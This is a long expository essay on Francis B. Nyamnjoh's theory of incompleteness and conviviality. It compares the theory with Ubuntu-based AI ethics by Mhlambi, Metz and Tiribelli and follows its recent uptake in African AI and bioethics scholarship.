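# Francis B. Nyamnjoh's idea of incompleteness in African AI ethics: uses, comparisons and criticisms

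## What Nyamnjoh means by incompleteness, and how the idea came to cover technology (2015–2024)

Incompleteness is the Cameroonian anthropologist Francis B. Nyamnjoh's idea that nothing is self-sufficient. People, things, institutions and bodies of knowledge all depend on others to become what they are, and this process never ends. Nyamnjoh, a professor at the University of Cape Town, developed the idea from about 2015 in writings on African identity, fiction and university research. Since 2024, a few scholars have used it in African AI ethics, the study of how African thought should inform the design and governance of artificial intelligence.

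Most work in that field starts instead from Ubuntu, a southern African family of ideas often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". *Ubuntu in AI Ethics* (2025), a Stellenbosch University seminar abstract, describes it as a relational philosophy that stresses interdependence and communal harmony. Nyamnjoh treats the two ideas as related. In *Reimagining African scholarship* (2024), a keynote address in Bloemfontein, he connects a favourite story about incompleteness with Ubuntu, which he takes to mean becoming through relationships. The Ubuntu saying is about persons, but incompleteness also covers nature, spirits, academic disciplines and telephones.

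Nyamnjoh has moved a good deal in his life, and he often draws on that experience. He was born in 1961 in Bum, in the Cameroon Grassfields, studied in Yaoundé, and took a doctorate in the sociology of communication at Leicester. He ran the publications programme of CODESRIA, a pan-African social science council in Dakar, before moving to Cape Town in 2009. These details come from *Convivial Scholarship in an Incomplete World* (Mohan and Nyamnjoh, 2024), an interview for Urmila Mohan's podcast on material culture and belief.

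### From incompleteness to conviviality

Nyamnjoh has defined incompleteness several times in slightly different words. In an essay on the anthropologist James Ferguson, he holds that no individual, culture or entity is entirely self-sufficient, and that each needs relationships with others, including "nonhumans and technologies", to activate its potential. The essay cites work from 2025, so this wording is recent, but his earlier definitions were also broad. In *ICTs as Juju* (2020), an essay in the International Sociological Association's magazine Global Dialogue, he lists nature, the supernatural, humans, human action and human achievements as incomplete. Nyamnjoh (2023) added human inventions to the list in *Incompleteness, mobility and conviviality*, the programme of a lecture series in Frankfurt.

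Nyamnjoh does not see incompleteness as a defect, and he thinks it cannot be remedied, because whatever people add to themselves brings its own dependence. The English word is therefore slightly misleading, since it can suggest missing pieces that somebody could find, as with a jigsaw. For Nyamnjoh, completeness is an illusion. One reviewer, on the website of the publisher Langaa RPCIG, reads it as the fantasy of pure autonomy, in which success is self-made and nobody else is needed. Nyamnjoh helped to found Langaa, so the review comes from a sympathetic source, but the reading fits what he writes.

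Nyamnjoh argues that incomplete beings are activated through mobility, the movement of people, things and ideas that brings them into contact with one another. In the interview with Mohan and Nyamnjoh, he recalls moving from Bum to Mankon, where he had to get used to another language, and then to Yaoundé, where people spoke French and Ewondo. Each time he brought what he had and met others with what they had. He argues that moving between neighbouring communities makes people cosmopolitan in the same way that crossing national borders does.

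Nyamnjoh holds that people energise one another through contact, which he calls the encounter. In the Bloemfontein keynote he explains this with a smartphone. A phone full of apps is useless without a charge, and even a charged phone needs airtime and data. Using it runs the battery down, but the conversation charges up the person at the other end, who charges the caller in return.

Conviviality is the disposition that makes such exchanges go well. It combines curiosity and humility towards others with a willingness to gain from difference without trying to conquer it. Nyamnjoh distinguishes his usage from accounts in which individuals are already complete when they decide to get along. In his account, people are already made of earlier encounters and have no finished self to protect.

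### The complete gentleman

Nyamnjoh's main illustration, which he retells at length in the keynote, is an episode from *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952), a novel by the Nigerian writer Amos Tutuola. The narrator, a great drinker, has lost the tapster who drew his palm wine, and sets out to find him. He comes to a town where the king is mourning the loss of his daughter. She had turned down one suitor after another. A skull, the relic of a dead man, heard about her and reasoned that a woman with such standards must want an extraordinary husband. He knew she would not be interested in a skull, so he borrowed the best body parts he could find and presented himself as "the complete gentleman". The princess agreed at once to follow him home. There he began giving back the parts he had borrowed, because he was a man of his word and honoured his debts.

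Borrowing gives the skull real power, since he gets what he wants and could not have got it alone. He also has to make strangers' limbs move as one body, which Nyamnjoh compares to a scholar pulling together knowledge from many places. But he never becomes complete, because the gentleman who looks like a single, perfect person still owes his body parts to the people who lent them.

Nyamnjoh then imagines a different ending, in which the skull wins the princess and refuses to give anything back, claiming that the lenders owe *him*. He would injure the people whose generosity made him and damage the practice of lending on which everyone relies. In Nyamnjoh's comic version, the skull becomes a football star on Lionel Messi's leg and keeps the leg. In both cases, the skull does wrong by trying to make a temporary completeness permanent.

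It is less clear what a debtor has to do. The skull returns the parts it borrowed, so the moral seems to be that borrowers should repay. But when a questioner pressed him on this, Nyamnjoh said that borrowed things need not go back to the lender as long as they keep circulating, and that the danger is in privatising, monopolising or immobilising them. This duty is looser and probably more workable for knowledge, which nobody can hand back, but it gives the original lender a weaker claim.

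The princess is a harder problem for the story, because the skull deceives her while dealing honestly with his lenders. Nyamnjoh says openly that the skull exploits human vanity. An audience member asked how the princess felt when she found out, and Nyamnjoh replied that her gullibility is a reminder to look beyond surface charm. This answer leaves the burden with the person deceived and omits anything the skull might have owed her. The omission matters more in the updated version Nyamnjoh goes on to sketch, where a digital-age skull studies the princess through social media and dating apps and picks his body parts to match her tastes.

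### Digital technology as juju

Nyamnjoh connects Tutuola to technology through juju. He uses the word as a rough translation of various West and Central African names for charms, spells, potions and similar objects, and in the Global Dialogue essay he defines it as "a technology of self-activation and self-extension". People want to know more, do more and be in more places than an ordinary body allows. Training the body, which Nyamnjoh calls our first juju, helps, but at some point the body needs assistance. A charm that lets its owner influence someone far away provides it, and so does a phone. His list of modern jujus includes photographs, books, electricity, washing machines, artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons.

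Nyamnjoh's argument is about what people use charms for and who has thought hard about it, so it doesn't depend on whether charms work. Colonial observers called it superstition to believe that a person could be present while absent. The internet and the mobile phone have made that condition ordinary, so Nyamnjoh suggests that scholars of digital life can learn from traditions that took it for granted. He gives the example of diviners in Cameroon, who summon relatives living abroad with computers and smartphones alongside what some of them prefer to call their "African electronics".

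Nyamnjoh made the same case in Accra, at a regional conference of the International Communication Association. According to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, he said that juju and information technology both make a person present at a distance, need activation before use, and tend to disappoint when needed most. He also said that the Western habit of calling juju satanic had stunted technological development in Africa, but the similarities between charms and phones are not evidence for that historical claim. MyJoyOnline also reports him suggesting that information technology "finds its bedrock" in juju. This is a stronger claim than he makes in the essay, where he says only that the two are not very different.

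People become dependent on their extensions. Juju relies on a complicated network of connections, so it can fail for reasons the user neither sees nor controls. People acquire devices they have not mastered and feel their own limits more sharply than before. Some extensions take away part of what their owners thought they had gained. Someone else may also be controlling the extension. Nyamnjoh quotes a proverb from the novelist Chinua Achebe about a little bird that dances on the path because its drummer is in the bush nearby. He compares the makers of spyware, who can switch on a phone's microphone without the owner's knowledge, to a spirit medium who drums clients into a frenzy.

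The essay's claims about power, though, are hard to reconcile. Nyamnjoh finds the growing powers of software designers and algorithms disturbing, and he notes that jujus form a hierarchy, with stronger ones giving their owners more control over other people. A few paragraphs later, he writes that power is not concentrated in a few hands and comes and goes without warning. This may be true of chiefs and kings, but he gives no reason to think it is true of the companies that own the networks.

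The comparison also blurs the line between person and tool. In the abstract for the juju lecture of 19 June 2023, Nyamnjoh argues that if humans are present in things and things in humans, then both are open-ended composites, and he asks his listeners to stop seeing people and machines as opposites competing for superiority. On a modest reading, an account of a person's abilities has to mention their phone, because it lets them do things and be reached in ways they otherwise couldn't. The bolder reading is that there is no fact about where the person stops. Nyamnjoh's language leans towards the bolder reading, but the lessons he draws about humility and dependence require only the modest one. Neither reading implies that the phone is a person or has interests of its own.

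### What Nyamnjoh has said about AI

By the time the Frankfurt lectures became a book, technology had become central to the project. In the table of contents on YouScribe, the juju lecture runs from page 85 to page 183, nearly as long as the other three lectures together. Nyamnjoh says much less about AI in particular.

AI was one item in a list in 2020, but the 2023 programme included the question of how West and Central African ideas might inform the growing ambivalence about digital technologies, "artificial intelligence (AI) in particular". That October, Nyamnjoh lectured to South African psychologists. The published text, *Incompleteness as a framework for convivial scholarship and practice in healing* (Nyamnjoh, 2024), quotes a World Health Organization statement that AI could search data on traditional medicine for promising treatments, subject to ethical safeguards. He calls this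 unsurprising but does not elaborate. In the 2024 keynote, he recommends that scholars copy the ease with which ChatGPT moves through networks of information while staying critical of its limits. He also proposes that the people trying to revive Lovedale Press, a historic South African publisher, consult AI.

The oddest item is a conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini on 4 November 2024, which Nyamnjoh (2024) published in full in *The Paradox of Powerful Weakness*. Gemini described itself as "a work in progress". Nyamnjoh asked whether it would be comfortable as a *permanent* work in progress, and what that implied about its potential to become all-powerful. He also asked which ideas of power characterise its designer, owner, user and consumer, and whether there is power in weakness. The questions are what one would expect from his theory, and the one about designers and owners is sharper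 than anything in the juju essay. Gemini agreed warmly that AI is always learning and should be humble, but its answers do not show what Nyamnjoh thinks, since chatbots readily adopt a user's wording.

The later essay on Ferguson mentions technologies but not AI, though it has some bearing on technology policy. Ferguson's book *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) criticised development agencies for treating poverty as a technical problem with a managerial solution. Nyamnjoh restates this criticism in his own terms, arguing that belief in a neutral, technically perfect intervention is another illusion of completeness because it leaves out the politics and relationships that determine who benefits.

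Others have made larger claims on his behalf. The phrase "this anxious age of artificial intelligence" in publicity for the lectures comes from Mamadou Diawara, the Frankfurt anthropologist who wrote the book's preface. The publisher's description, reproduced in the Frobenius Institute's *Publication of the Ad. E. Jensen Lecture 2023*, turns a question from Nyamnjoh's programme into a claim that the lectures indicate how to draw on African ideas in responding to AI.

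### A warning to decolonial scholars

Diawara is also the source of the often-repeated summary that Nyamnjoh cautions the "missionaries of decoloniality" against replacing one illusion of completeness with another. In this case Nyamnjoh's own words support the summary, though they are milder. He makes the argument through what he calls convivial scholarship, meaning research that treats every discipline and tradition as partial and works across them, including with people outside universities. His example is the Covid-19 pandemic, for which no discipline had a ready-made template. He is trying to practise convivial scholarship in a project on the ethics of health technologies, which he runs with the bioethicist Jantina de Vries.

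Nyamnjoh agrees with decolonial scholars that dismantling the dominance of Western knowledge is necessary, but he objects when they picture the outcome as total victory. A complete break with colonial education would be like the skull's complete unravelling, and he doubts that people formed by that education, up to what he jokingly calls a PhD in coloniality, could carry it out. A purified African tradition would also be incomplete. After CODESRIA established an African perspective in social science, a 1997 volume, *Engendering African Social Sciences*, showed how far men's voices dominated it. Concerns with youth, language and sexuality followed. Scholars who believed the African perspective was already complete would have had to treat each of these challenges as an attack.

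A self-described devil's advocate asked Nyamnjoh what happens if only one side is convivial, or if, in the smartphone analogy, one phone simply drains the other. Nyamnjoh answered that convivial scholarship does not ignore inequality, and that scholars should challenge bias at conferences as feminists have done. He conceded that CODESRIA itself works within the hierarchies it opposes. His answer is candid, but it gives the drained party nothing to do except complain. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he urges scholars to share ideas even at the risk of theft, but then gives the sensible, though less convivial, advice to choose carefully whom they share with.

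### Description and advice

Much of the theory describes how people and disciplines depend on others, how persons are composites, and how devices fail and create new needs. In other parts, Nyamnjoh recommends that people acknowledge debts, keep borrowed power in circulation, approach strangers with curiosity, and stop trying to win outright. Conviviality is also a recommendation, although he sometimes writes as though incompleteness automatically produces it.

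Nyamnjoh moves quickly from describing incompleteness to recommending that people embrace it. In the abstract of a 2022 essay on citizenship, he observes that no institution is perfect, "hence the need to humbly (and even enthusiastically) embrace incompleteness". This conclusion requires another premise. A skull who keeps his borrowed legs depends on his lenders just as much as one who returns them, so dependence alone cannot show that he should return them.

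Nyamnjoh offers two premises. The first is a prediction that people who accept their incompleteness early do better and people who hoard stagnate. His own picture of academic life counts against it, since he complains that a scholar can ignore African research altogether and still pass for an expert on Africa. The second is a moral judgement that hoarders wrong the people who helped them. The second is much more convincing, but it concerns what people owe each other, so someone could accept every descriptive claim in the theory and still reject it.

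## The Ubuntu-based accounts of AI that came first (2020–2023)

The scholars who brought Ubuntu into AI ethics start from the question of what people owe each other, which is the least developed part of Nyamnjoh's theory. Sabelo Mhlambi, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Carr Center, argues that AI inherited a mistaken idea of what a person is. Thaddeus Metz, a moral philosopher at the University of Pretoria, has a theory of which beings matter morally and has also argued about what AI systems should be programmed to do.

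### Mhlambi on the rational individual

In the abstract of his 2020 Carr Center paper, *From Rationality to Relationality* (available in The Living Library), Mhlambi starts from the traditional Western view that rationality makes someone a person. He argues that this standard excluded people from the beginning. Enlightenment-era arguments about reason helped to justify denying people full personhood because of their race or sex, and colonial powers imposed the accompanying individualism on the people they ruled.

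In the abstract of a talk at the University of Toronto, Mhlambi traces the ideal of rationality from the logic machines of Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan thinker, through Alan Turing's "thinking machines" to modern AI. Mhlambi argues that people assume machines are rational and so overlook that machine learning copies patterns from its data, including discriminatory ones. The data come from societies shaped by those older exclusions, so Mhlambi is not surprised that the AI industry reproduces them.

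A model trained on discriminatory records will tend to repeat the discrimination, whatever its engineers believe about personhood, so the conclusion about biased data doesn't depend on the history of philosophy. The history is more useful for explaining why people trust the result, since anyone who thinks of good judgement as detached calculation will find a calculating machine reassuring.

Mhlambi instead understands personhood through relationships. Wright (2020), in a *Research summary* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that Mhlambi breaks the word Ubuntu into *ubu*, a state of being and becoming, and *ntu*, the continuous process of becoming a person. On this view, people sustain their personhood by serving their community. Personhood rests on three interdependent pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who commits a serious offence against these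 pillars may be called *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", but is still biologically human and can regain personhood.

This sounds alarming if "person" means a bearer of rights. Wareham (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, makes it less alarming by separating two meanings of the word. In the threshold sense, a person is a being with full moral status. In the perfectionist sense, which is more common in African philosophy, a person is someone who has achieved moral excellence. President Kaunda of Zambia reportedly confused his guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person", meaning it as high praise. Wareham points out that people do not lose their rights by failing to be persons in the perfectionist sense.

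### What changes if personhood is relational

According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper (2020), Mhlambi concludes that AI's harms, especially those of automated decision-making, are in essence violations of relational personhood. One of Mhlambi's examples is surveillance capitalism, the practice of watching people closely to predict and manipulate what they do. In Wright's account of the argument, predictive policing reduces people to data points and treats them as separate from their community, which weakens both the people and the community. Mhlambi also writes about data coloniality, in which companies extract data in the name of computing much as colonisers extracted wealth in the name of progress.

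A liberal critic could object to most of this without mentioning Ubuntu, on the ground that nobody consented. The relational premise matters most when someone did consent. In the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Anye Nyamnjoh, a different scholar from Francis B. Nyamnjoh, contrasts relational views with the dominant model of data governance, which treats privacy as a personal right and consent as a discrete transaction. But data about one person also affect others. For instance, someone who sends a DNA sample to a company also discloses facts about siblings who have not consented. If the harm falls on a set of relationships, one member's consent cannot excuse it.

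On governance, Mhlambi therefore argues that developers should judge an AI system by its effects on the whole community, including the natural environment, and should attend to the dignity of everyone it affects. In an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he accepts that a process aiming at fairness and consensus will be slow. He also told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that dependence on companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Google makes it almost impossible for people to determine their own futures. On this view, much of the problem would remain even if these companies made fairer products.

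It is less clear how a regulator would apply the three pillars when they conflict. The frightened residents of a neighbourhood might well agree to predictive policing and call the result social harmony. The young men the police then stop would have a complaint about dignity that their neighbours' consensus would not answer. Mhlambi clearly means to protect the marginalised, but giving their dignity priority over the community's peace needs a justification beyond the claim that persons are relational.

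Applying the idea of lost personhood to machines also carries some risk. Wright suggests that an AI system could in principle hold personhood through service and lose it through surveillance. But taking personhood away from software has no consequences for its owners. The companies and officials who chose to deploy it are the ones who can repair the damage, so any judgement about misconduct needs to include them.

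### Relational autonomy

Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, apply the argument to autonomy, a standard principle in AI ethics guidelines. They object that the guidelines understand autonomy as rational self-determination, a mainly liberal notion from Western philosophy. As a result, the guidelines miss many ways of violating people's autonomy and a wider range of harms connected with the legacy of colonialism. To remedy this, they draw on Ubuntu and on theories of relational autonomy from moral philosophy, according to which social conditions help determine whether people can direct their own lives.

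In *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023), Simona Tiribelli, a philosopher at the University of Macerata, notes that AI guidelines often reduce autonomy to control over a system, privacy or the freedom to withdraw consent. A person can have all of these and still have fewer options because of injustice. Oppression may also have shaped their judgement, so that careful reflection only rationalises the oppression. Relational theorists therefore look at the conditions in which people choose. Communitarians emphasise social support and recognition, while Ubuntu ethics emphasises solidarity.

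One of Tiribelli's examples is a system that many American hospitals used to decide who should get into special care programmes. It used past medical spending as a proxy for need. Hospitals and insurers had traditionally spent less on Black patients, so the system underestimated how much care those patients needed. Tiribelli argues against fixing such cases with parity models, which are designed to produce equal performance and outputs for every member of a group, because they do not address the surrounding inequality. She wants developers to use AI to investigate where the bias comes from, which unequal power relations it reflects and who sustains them.

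This is good advice, but little of it depends on Ubuntu. Tiribelli herself says that feminist and communitarian philosophers also treat autonomy as relational, and an epidemiologist could have told the hospitals that spending is a poor measure of illness without drawing on any of these philosophies. Telling people that oppression has tainted their choices is also dangerous, because a designer who believes this might feel entitled to override those choices. Tiribelli's call to put marginalised people at the centre of design helps only if they can refuse a system as well as advise on it.

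### Metz on who counts

Metz (2011) takes a different approach to relationships in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, which appeared in print in 2012. He tries to explain several common judgements about whose interests matter. Many people think that humans and animals have the same kind of moral status in different degrees, that a severely mentally incapacitated human has a higher status than an animal with identical internal properties, and that a newborn has a higher status than a foetus in mid-to-late pregnancy. Individualist theories base status on a being's internal properties, such as rationality, so they cannot easily explain why two beings with the same internal properties would differ in status. Holist theories give status only to groups.

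Metz argues that a being's moral status rises with its capacity for harmonious relationships with human beings. Wareham describes the two sides of this capacity. A *subject* can think of itself and others as a "we", coordinate with them towards shared ends, and feel good when they flourish and bad when they flounder. An *object* is something that typical humans could include in their "we", sympathise with, and benefit or harm. Rocks are neither, most wild animals are only objects, and persons, in the threshold sense, have strong capacities to be both.

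Because status in this theory depends on a capacity for relationships, a hermit with no friends has as much of it as anyone else. Being able to be the object of a relationship also counts, so the theory includes people with severe dementia, who may be unable to return the care that others give them. And because the relationships are with typical humans, who identify more easily with other humans, a person with severe dementia has a higher status than a chimpanzee with similar mental abilities.

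The appeal to typical humans is the most vulnerable part. Wareham asks whether a likeable mammal would have higher moral standing than an ugly or bad-tempered one, and whether people with severe deformities would count for less. Metz has a partial reply, since he requires large differences that stem from human nature and would persist if people were fully informed about both beings. This excludes passing prejudice but not a deep, well-informed aversion, and it seems wrong for a being's standing to depend on whether other people overcome their aversion to it.

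Wareham then applies the theory to machines and concludes that an AI could in principle be a person. The object side is fairly easy to satisfy, because people already treat robots as companions and sympathise with fictional ones. The subject side is harder, because a machine might only simulate concern. Wareham replies that wrongly denying moral status is worse than wrongly granting it, which history supports to some extent. He adds that a device storing a reply for every possible conversation would need more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe, so a machine that consistently passes our tests is probably not just simulating concern.

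The second reply is weaker now that chatbots can produce sympathetic conversation from patterns learned from human writing, without storing every answer in advance. The impossibility of a giant answer book therefore does not show that a machine that converses sympathetically feels anything. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, describes chatbots as machines that simulate human social life but do not share in it. On Metz's theory, such a chatbot could be an object of affection but not a subject, so it would fall short of personhood however much its users loved it.

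Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022) apply a different Ubuntu-based standard in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*. They argue that Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, has moral standing because of her relational qualities and pro-social virtues. Klara narrates the novel, which helps their case because it gives readers far more evidence of an inner life than anyone has for a real machine.

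### Metz against maximizing utility

Besides knowing which beings have moral status, a programmer needs to know how a machine should treat them. A utilitarian would have the machine do whatever produces the greatest balance of good over bad for human beings in the long run. In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, Metz (2021) rejects this approach on the basis of four values salient in sub-Saharan ethics: human dignity, group rights, family first and self-sacrifice. He expects these values to appeal to people from other traditions too.

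These values conflict with maximization in different ways. A maximizer will inflict a grave wrong on one person if enough others gain, which is hard to reconcile with dignity. It adds up the welfare of individuals, so it gives no independent weight to a right that a people holds as a group. It also counts a stranger's welfare as much as a daughter's. And it must condemn a parent who gives up more than the child gains, because the parent's welfare counts too. This conflict over self-sacrifice is surprising, since critics usually complain that utilitarianism demands too much of it.

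Dignity is the strongest of the four as a guide to programming, because it constrains any system that has power over people. Family first is much less suitable for public systems. A household robot might reasonably serve its own household before the neighbours, but a hospital system that moved the administrator's cousin up the queue would be corrupt. Designers would have to decide whose family a machine should favour, and most government systems shouldn't favour any family.

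### How these accounts differ from incompleteness

The bibliography of Tiribelli's article contains no work by Francis B. Nyamnjoh. This finding does not extend to the reference lists of Mhlambi's 2020 paper, Mhlambi and Tiribelli's paper, Metz's papers on status and utility, *African Data Ethics* (2025), or the 2025 article in which Kinfe Yilma questions whether Ubuntu is as pan-African and as clear as its advocates assume. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation of separate statements, and resemblances between them are not evidence of influence.

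| | Mhlambi | Metz | Nyamnjoh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a person? | Someone who sustains personhood by serving a community, and can lose it | A being with strong capacities to give and receive care | A composite of earlier encounters that is never complete |
| Can an artificial thing be a partner? | Perhaps, through service to the community | In principle, if it can care about people and they can care about it | Things already extend people's powers, whether or not they can care |
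| Is harmony the goal? | Yes, along with social progress and dignity | Yes, in the form of shared identity and solidarity | Less so; people should gain from difference without conquering it |
| Is there a test of right action? | Three values to protect | Limits on maximizing utility, within a wider moral theory | No test, but advice to acknowledge debts and keep borrowed power moving |

The Ubuntu-based accounts differ most sharply from Nyamnjoh's view of persons in Wright's summary of Mhlambi, where an incomplete person becomes complete by serving the community. For Nyamnjoh, service could not make a person complete, because nothing ever becomes complete. But not all African philosophies of personhood differ from his view in this way. Wareham quotes the Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo, who wrote in 2010 that "the project of becoming a person is always incomplete". Masolo was writing about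 moral growth, however, while Nyamnjoh also considers disciplines and telephones incomplete.

Metz's theory raises the question of what an artificial partner is capable of, whereas Nyamnjoh's juju essay draws attention to the people around it. If a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night, a follower of Metz would ask whether the chatbot can care about him. A follower of Nyamnjoh could leave that unsettled and examine what the chatbot lets him do, what new dependence it creates and who controls it. These questions are easier to investigate and more useful to a regulator, but they don't help decide whether anyone could wrong the chatbot. De Vries (2024), in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*, goes further in Nyamnjoh's direction and imagines a "dispersed human" bound up with technologies inside and outside the body.

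The accounts differ less over harmony than they first seem to. For Metz, harmony requires people to identify with each other and care how the others fare, not just to avoid conflict. Conviviality requires less, because two strangers can trade, argue and learn from each other without identifying with each other or sharing any goals. Conviviality is therefore a more realistic standard for people who distrust one another. It also offers less protection, because a curious and humble trading partner may still not care what happens to the other side.

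Metz comes closest to offering a test of right action. In a reply to critics of his book *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), he presents it as a general ethical theory that accounts for moral intuitions at least as well as standard utilitarianism does. Such a test matters in Tiribelli's hospital case, where Metz's appeal to dignity gives a reason to reject a system that discounts sick people because others spent too little on them, even if the system saves money overall. Mhlambi's three pillars also support rejecting the system, and they draw attention to the history behind the spending. On Nyamnjoh's theory, the hospital owes something in return for the patients' records it used to build the system, but it would still have to decide which patients get the places.

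## How scholars brought incompleteness into the ethics of AI (2024–2026)

Incompleteness reached AI ethics through bioethics. In July 2024 Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, published *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics*. The article is about global health and hardly mentions AI, but it gives a reason for preferring Nyamnjoh's idea to Ubuntu, and several people who later applied incompleteness to AI cite it or know its author. De Vries wrote it alone, and the other names in some database records are apparently its reviewers'.

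### Why de Vries looked beyond Ubuntu

De Vries argues that people imagine Africa as short of theories, much as they imagine it short of food and stable government. This picture allowed bioethicists to import principles such as autonomy and individual rights wholesale, as if African research settings had no ethics of their own. More recently, scholars have tried to make amends by drawing on African philosophy, but most have drawn only on Ubuntu. They present it as settled, coherent and shared by all Africans, and then apply it to one practical problem after another. Her examples include papers on big data and the environment, and Mhlambi's paper on AI.

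De Vries points out that philosophers who use the word Ubuntu disagree about the standing of the individual within the community, and about whether objects or future people have moral status. Bernard Matolino doubts that such ideas describe what it is like to be human across the whole continent. Nyasha Mboti has called definitions of Ubuntu "consistently and purposefully fuzzy", and feminist critics say that the stress on community has helped to preserve patriarchy. De Vries worries that an idea turned into a formula can no longer be used to criticise anything.

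De Vries's complaint fits the literature as a whole better than it fits Mhlambi, whose paper she lists among others without examining its argument. Mhlambi and Metz disagree about whether someone can lose personhood. Their disagreement supports de Vries's claim that Ubuntu is unsettled, but it also suggests that at least some people in AI ethics were doing philosophy with it rather than following a recipe. De Vries says she does not want to undermine scholars who find Ubuntu useful.

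She turns to Nyamnjoh partly because his theory rejects the divisions between African and Western, modern and traditional, and human and non-human, which she thinks drove colonial conquest. She also uses it to explain dehumanisation, arguing that people who hold a fantasy of the complete human being as white, self-made and economically free will see others as less human the further they fall from it. One of her examples is research on child malnutrition that leaves out the parents' grief, shame or resilience. Finally, if knowledge always comes from encounters, nobody has to sort ideas into African and Western before using them.

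De Vries uses incompleteness partly to diagnose what has gone wrong in bioethics, but mostly as an attitude of humility and curiosity that she asks her colleagues to adopt. Quoting Nyamnjoh, she adds that convivial scholars need not accommodate people who play "zero-sum games of conquest", and that they should name and shame abuses. This condition bears on the worry about one-sided conviviality raised at his Bloemfontein keynote. It makes the attitude less meek, although naming and shaming works only on people who care about their reputation.

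De Vries mentions generative AI once, alongside synthetic embryos, in the passage about a dispersed human. She adds there that African theories of movement and encounter could show in practice what a pluriversal ethics would look like, with several traditions shaping common rules. She attributes this potential to a line of African thinkers that includes Nyamnjoh, but she does not describe the practice or give advice on building or regulating chatbots.

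The funder Wellcome's summary of de Vries's joint project with Nyamnjoh, *Incompleteness and the ethics of new and emerging health technologies*, defines conviviality as "living together in a world of kindness where everybody belongs". This is much softer than Nyamnjoh's own account, in which strangers can compete and argue as long as they do not try to conquer each other. EthicsLab lists incompleteness and conviviality among its working concepts, and they seem to shape how the lab runs its programme. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh (2025), in *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa*, describes residencies, retreats, webinars and small grants that support "critical, creative, and convivial work".

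### The Copenhagen workshop

In May 2025 the ETHOS Lab at the IT University of Copenhagen held a workshop on African feminist AI. Alena Thiel, an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen's Centre of African Studies, organised it, and Anye Nyamnjoh gave a keynote. Participants brought artefacts from their research and looked for connections among them, a method Thiel calls convivial qualitative analysis. A diagram from the workshop links "incompleteness" to "inclusive AI systems" and to "large image models", and another line leads to "convivial GPT". Thiel does not explain what a convivial GPT would do differently from other GPTs.

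The workshop led to a series of posts in 2026 on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science, technology and computing. In the introduction to the series, *Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI*, Thiel (2026) objects to recent scholarship that looks for authentically African concerns about technology, because this search once again treats Africa as distant and different. Thiel also doubts that broad terms such as "data colonialism" can cover effects that vary with gender, class and ability. Thiel uses incompleteness mainly to diagnose problems in how people argue about African AI, and recommends epistemic humility in response.

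The objection to authenticity resembles Nyamnjoh's warning to decolonial scholars, but Thiel takes it from de Vries, quoting her sentence about dualisms. Thiel cites a 2017 article by Nyamnjoh for that sentence, whereas de Vries cited his 2023 book. The error is harmless, but it indicates that part of the theory reached Copenhagen second-hand.

Thiel says that a call to foreground incompleteness and conviviality connects the posts in the series, though this is truer of some than of others. Nicole Ahoya's CASTAC post, *"Tech-ing" the "Justice Gap" and/or (Re)imagining Access to Justice in Africa* (2026), discusses campaigns to close a global "justice gap", which one conference speaker put at 5.1 billion unmet needs. Kenya's judiciary is drafting a policy on using AI for transcription, legal research and predictive analytics, and Ahoya asks who decides what justice means when court data shape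 such systems. Ahoya draws on de Vries for the point about Africa's supposed lack of theory, not for the theory of incompleteness, and cites Anye Nyamnjoh, not Francis, on who takes part in making the world.

### What written Sesotho leaves out

The most detailed application in the series is CASTAC's *Automating Language, Losing Relationality*, which Mpho Primus and Siri Lamoureaux published in July 2026. It grew out of a conversation between a South African computational linguist whose first language is Sesotho and a linguistic anthropologist. It begins with a grandmother who pauses before answering a child. What she means depends on her tone, their shared history, the setting and the silence, and Primus and Lamoureaux say none of this enters the training data of today's large language models.

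Sesotho, like most Bantu languages, uses the pitch of a syllable to distinguish words and grammatical forms. The written word *o* can mean "you" when spoken low and "he" or "she" when spoken high. Colonial and postcolonial linguists designed spelling systems that left tone out, so a model trained on written Sesotho, much of it religious or encyclopedic, learns from text that doesn't mark these differences. Recovering tone from speech takes a lot of work. In an example that accompanies the post, an expert listens to a recording, checks it against a pitch curve and labels each syllable high or low by hand.

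Primus and Lamoureaux think that more than pitch disappears, because in Sesotho and isiZulu what people say cannot be separated from who is speaking, to whom, and under what moral or ritual conditions. Ordinary speakers also mix languages. In SAfriSenti, a collection of South African tweets labelled for sentiment, more than a third switch between languages. Developers prefer standardised text because it is easier to collect and process, which favours writing over speech.

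Primus and Lamoureaux have stronger evidence about spelling than about language models. They cite two papers to show that models flatten language into statistical patterns. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested how systems drew inferences between English sentences. In 2020, Bender and Koller argued on theoretical grounds that a system trained only on text cannot learn what speakers mean by it. Both papers came out before ChatGPT, and neither tested a model on Sesotho.

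A model may understand a Sesotho text even though the spelling leaves out tone marks. Literate Sesotho speakers read the same spelling and can usually tell from context whether *o* means "you" or "she". A model trained on enough text might learn to do this too, but only testing can show whether it has. The missing marks matter much more when a system has to speak aloud, because it must produce one tone or the other.

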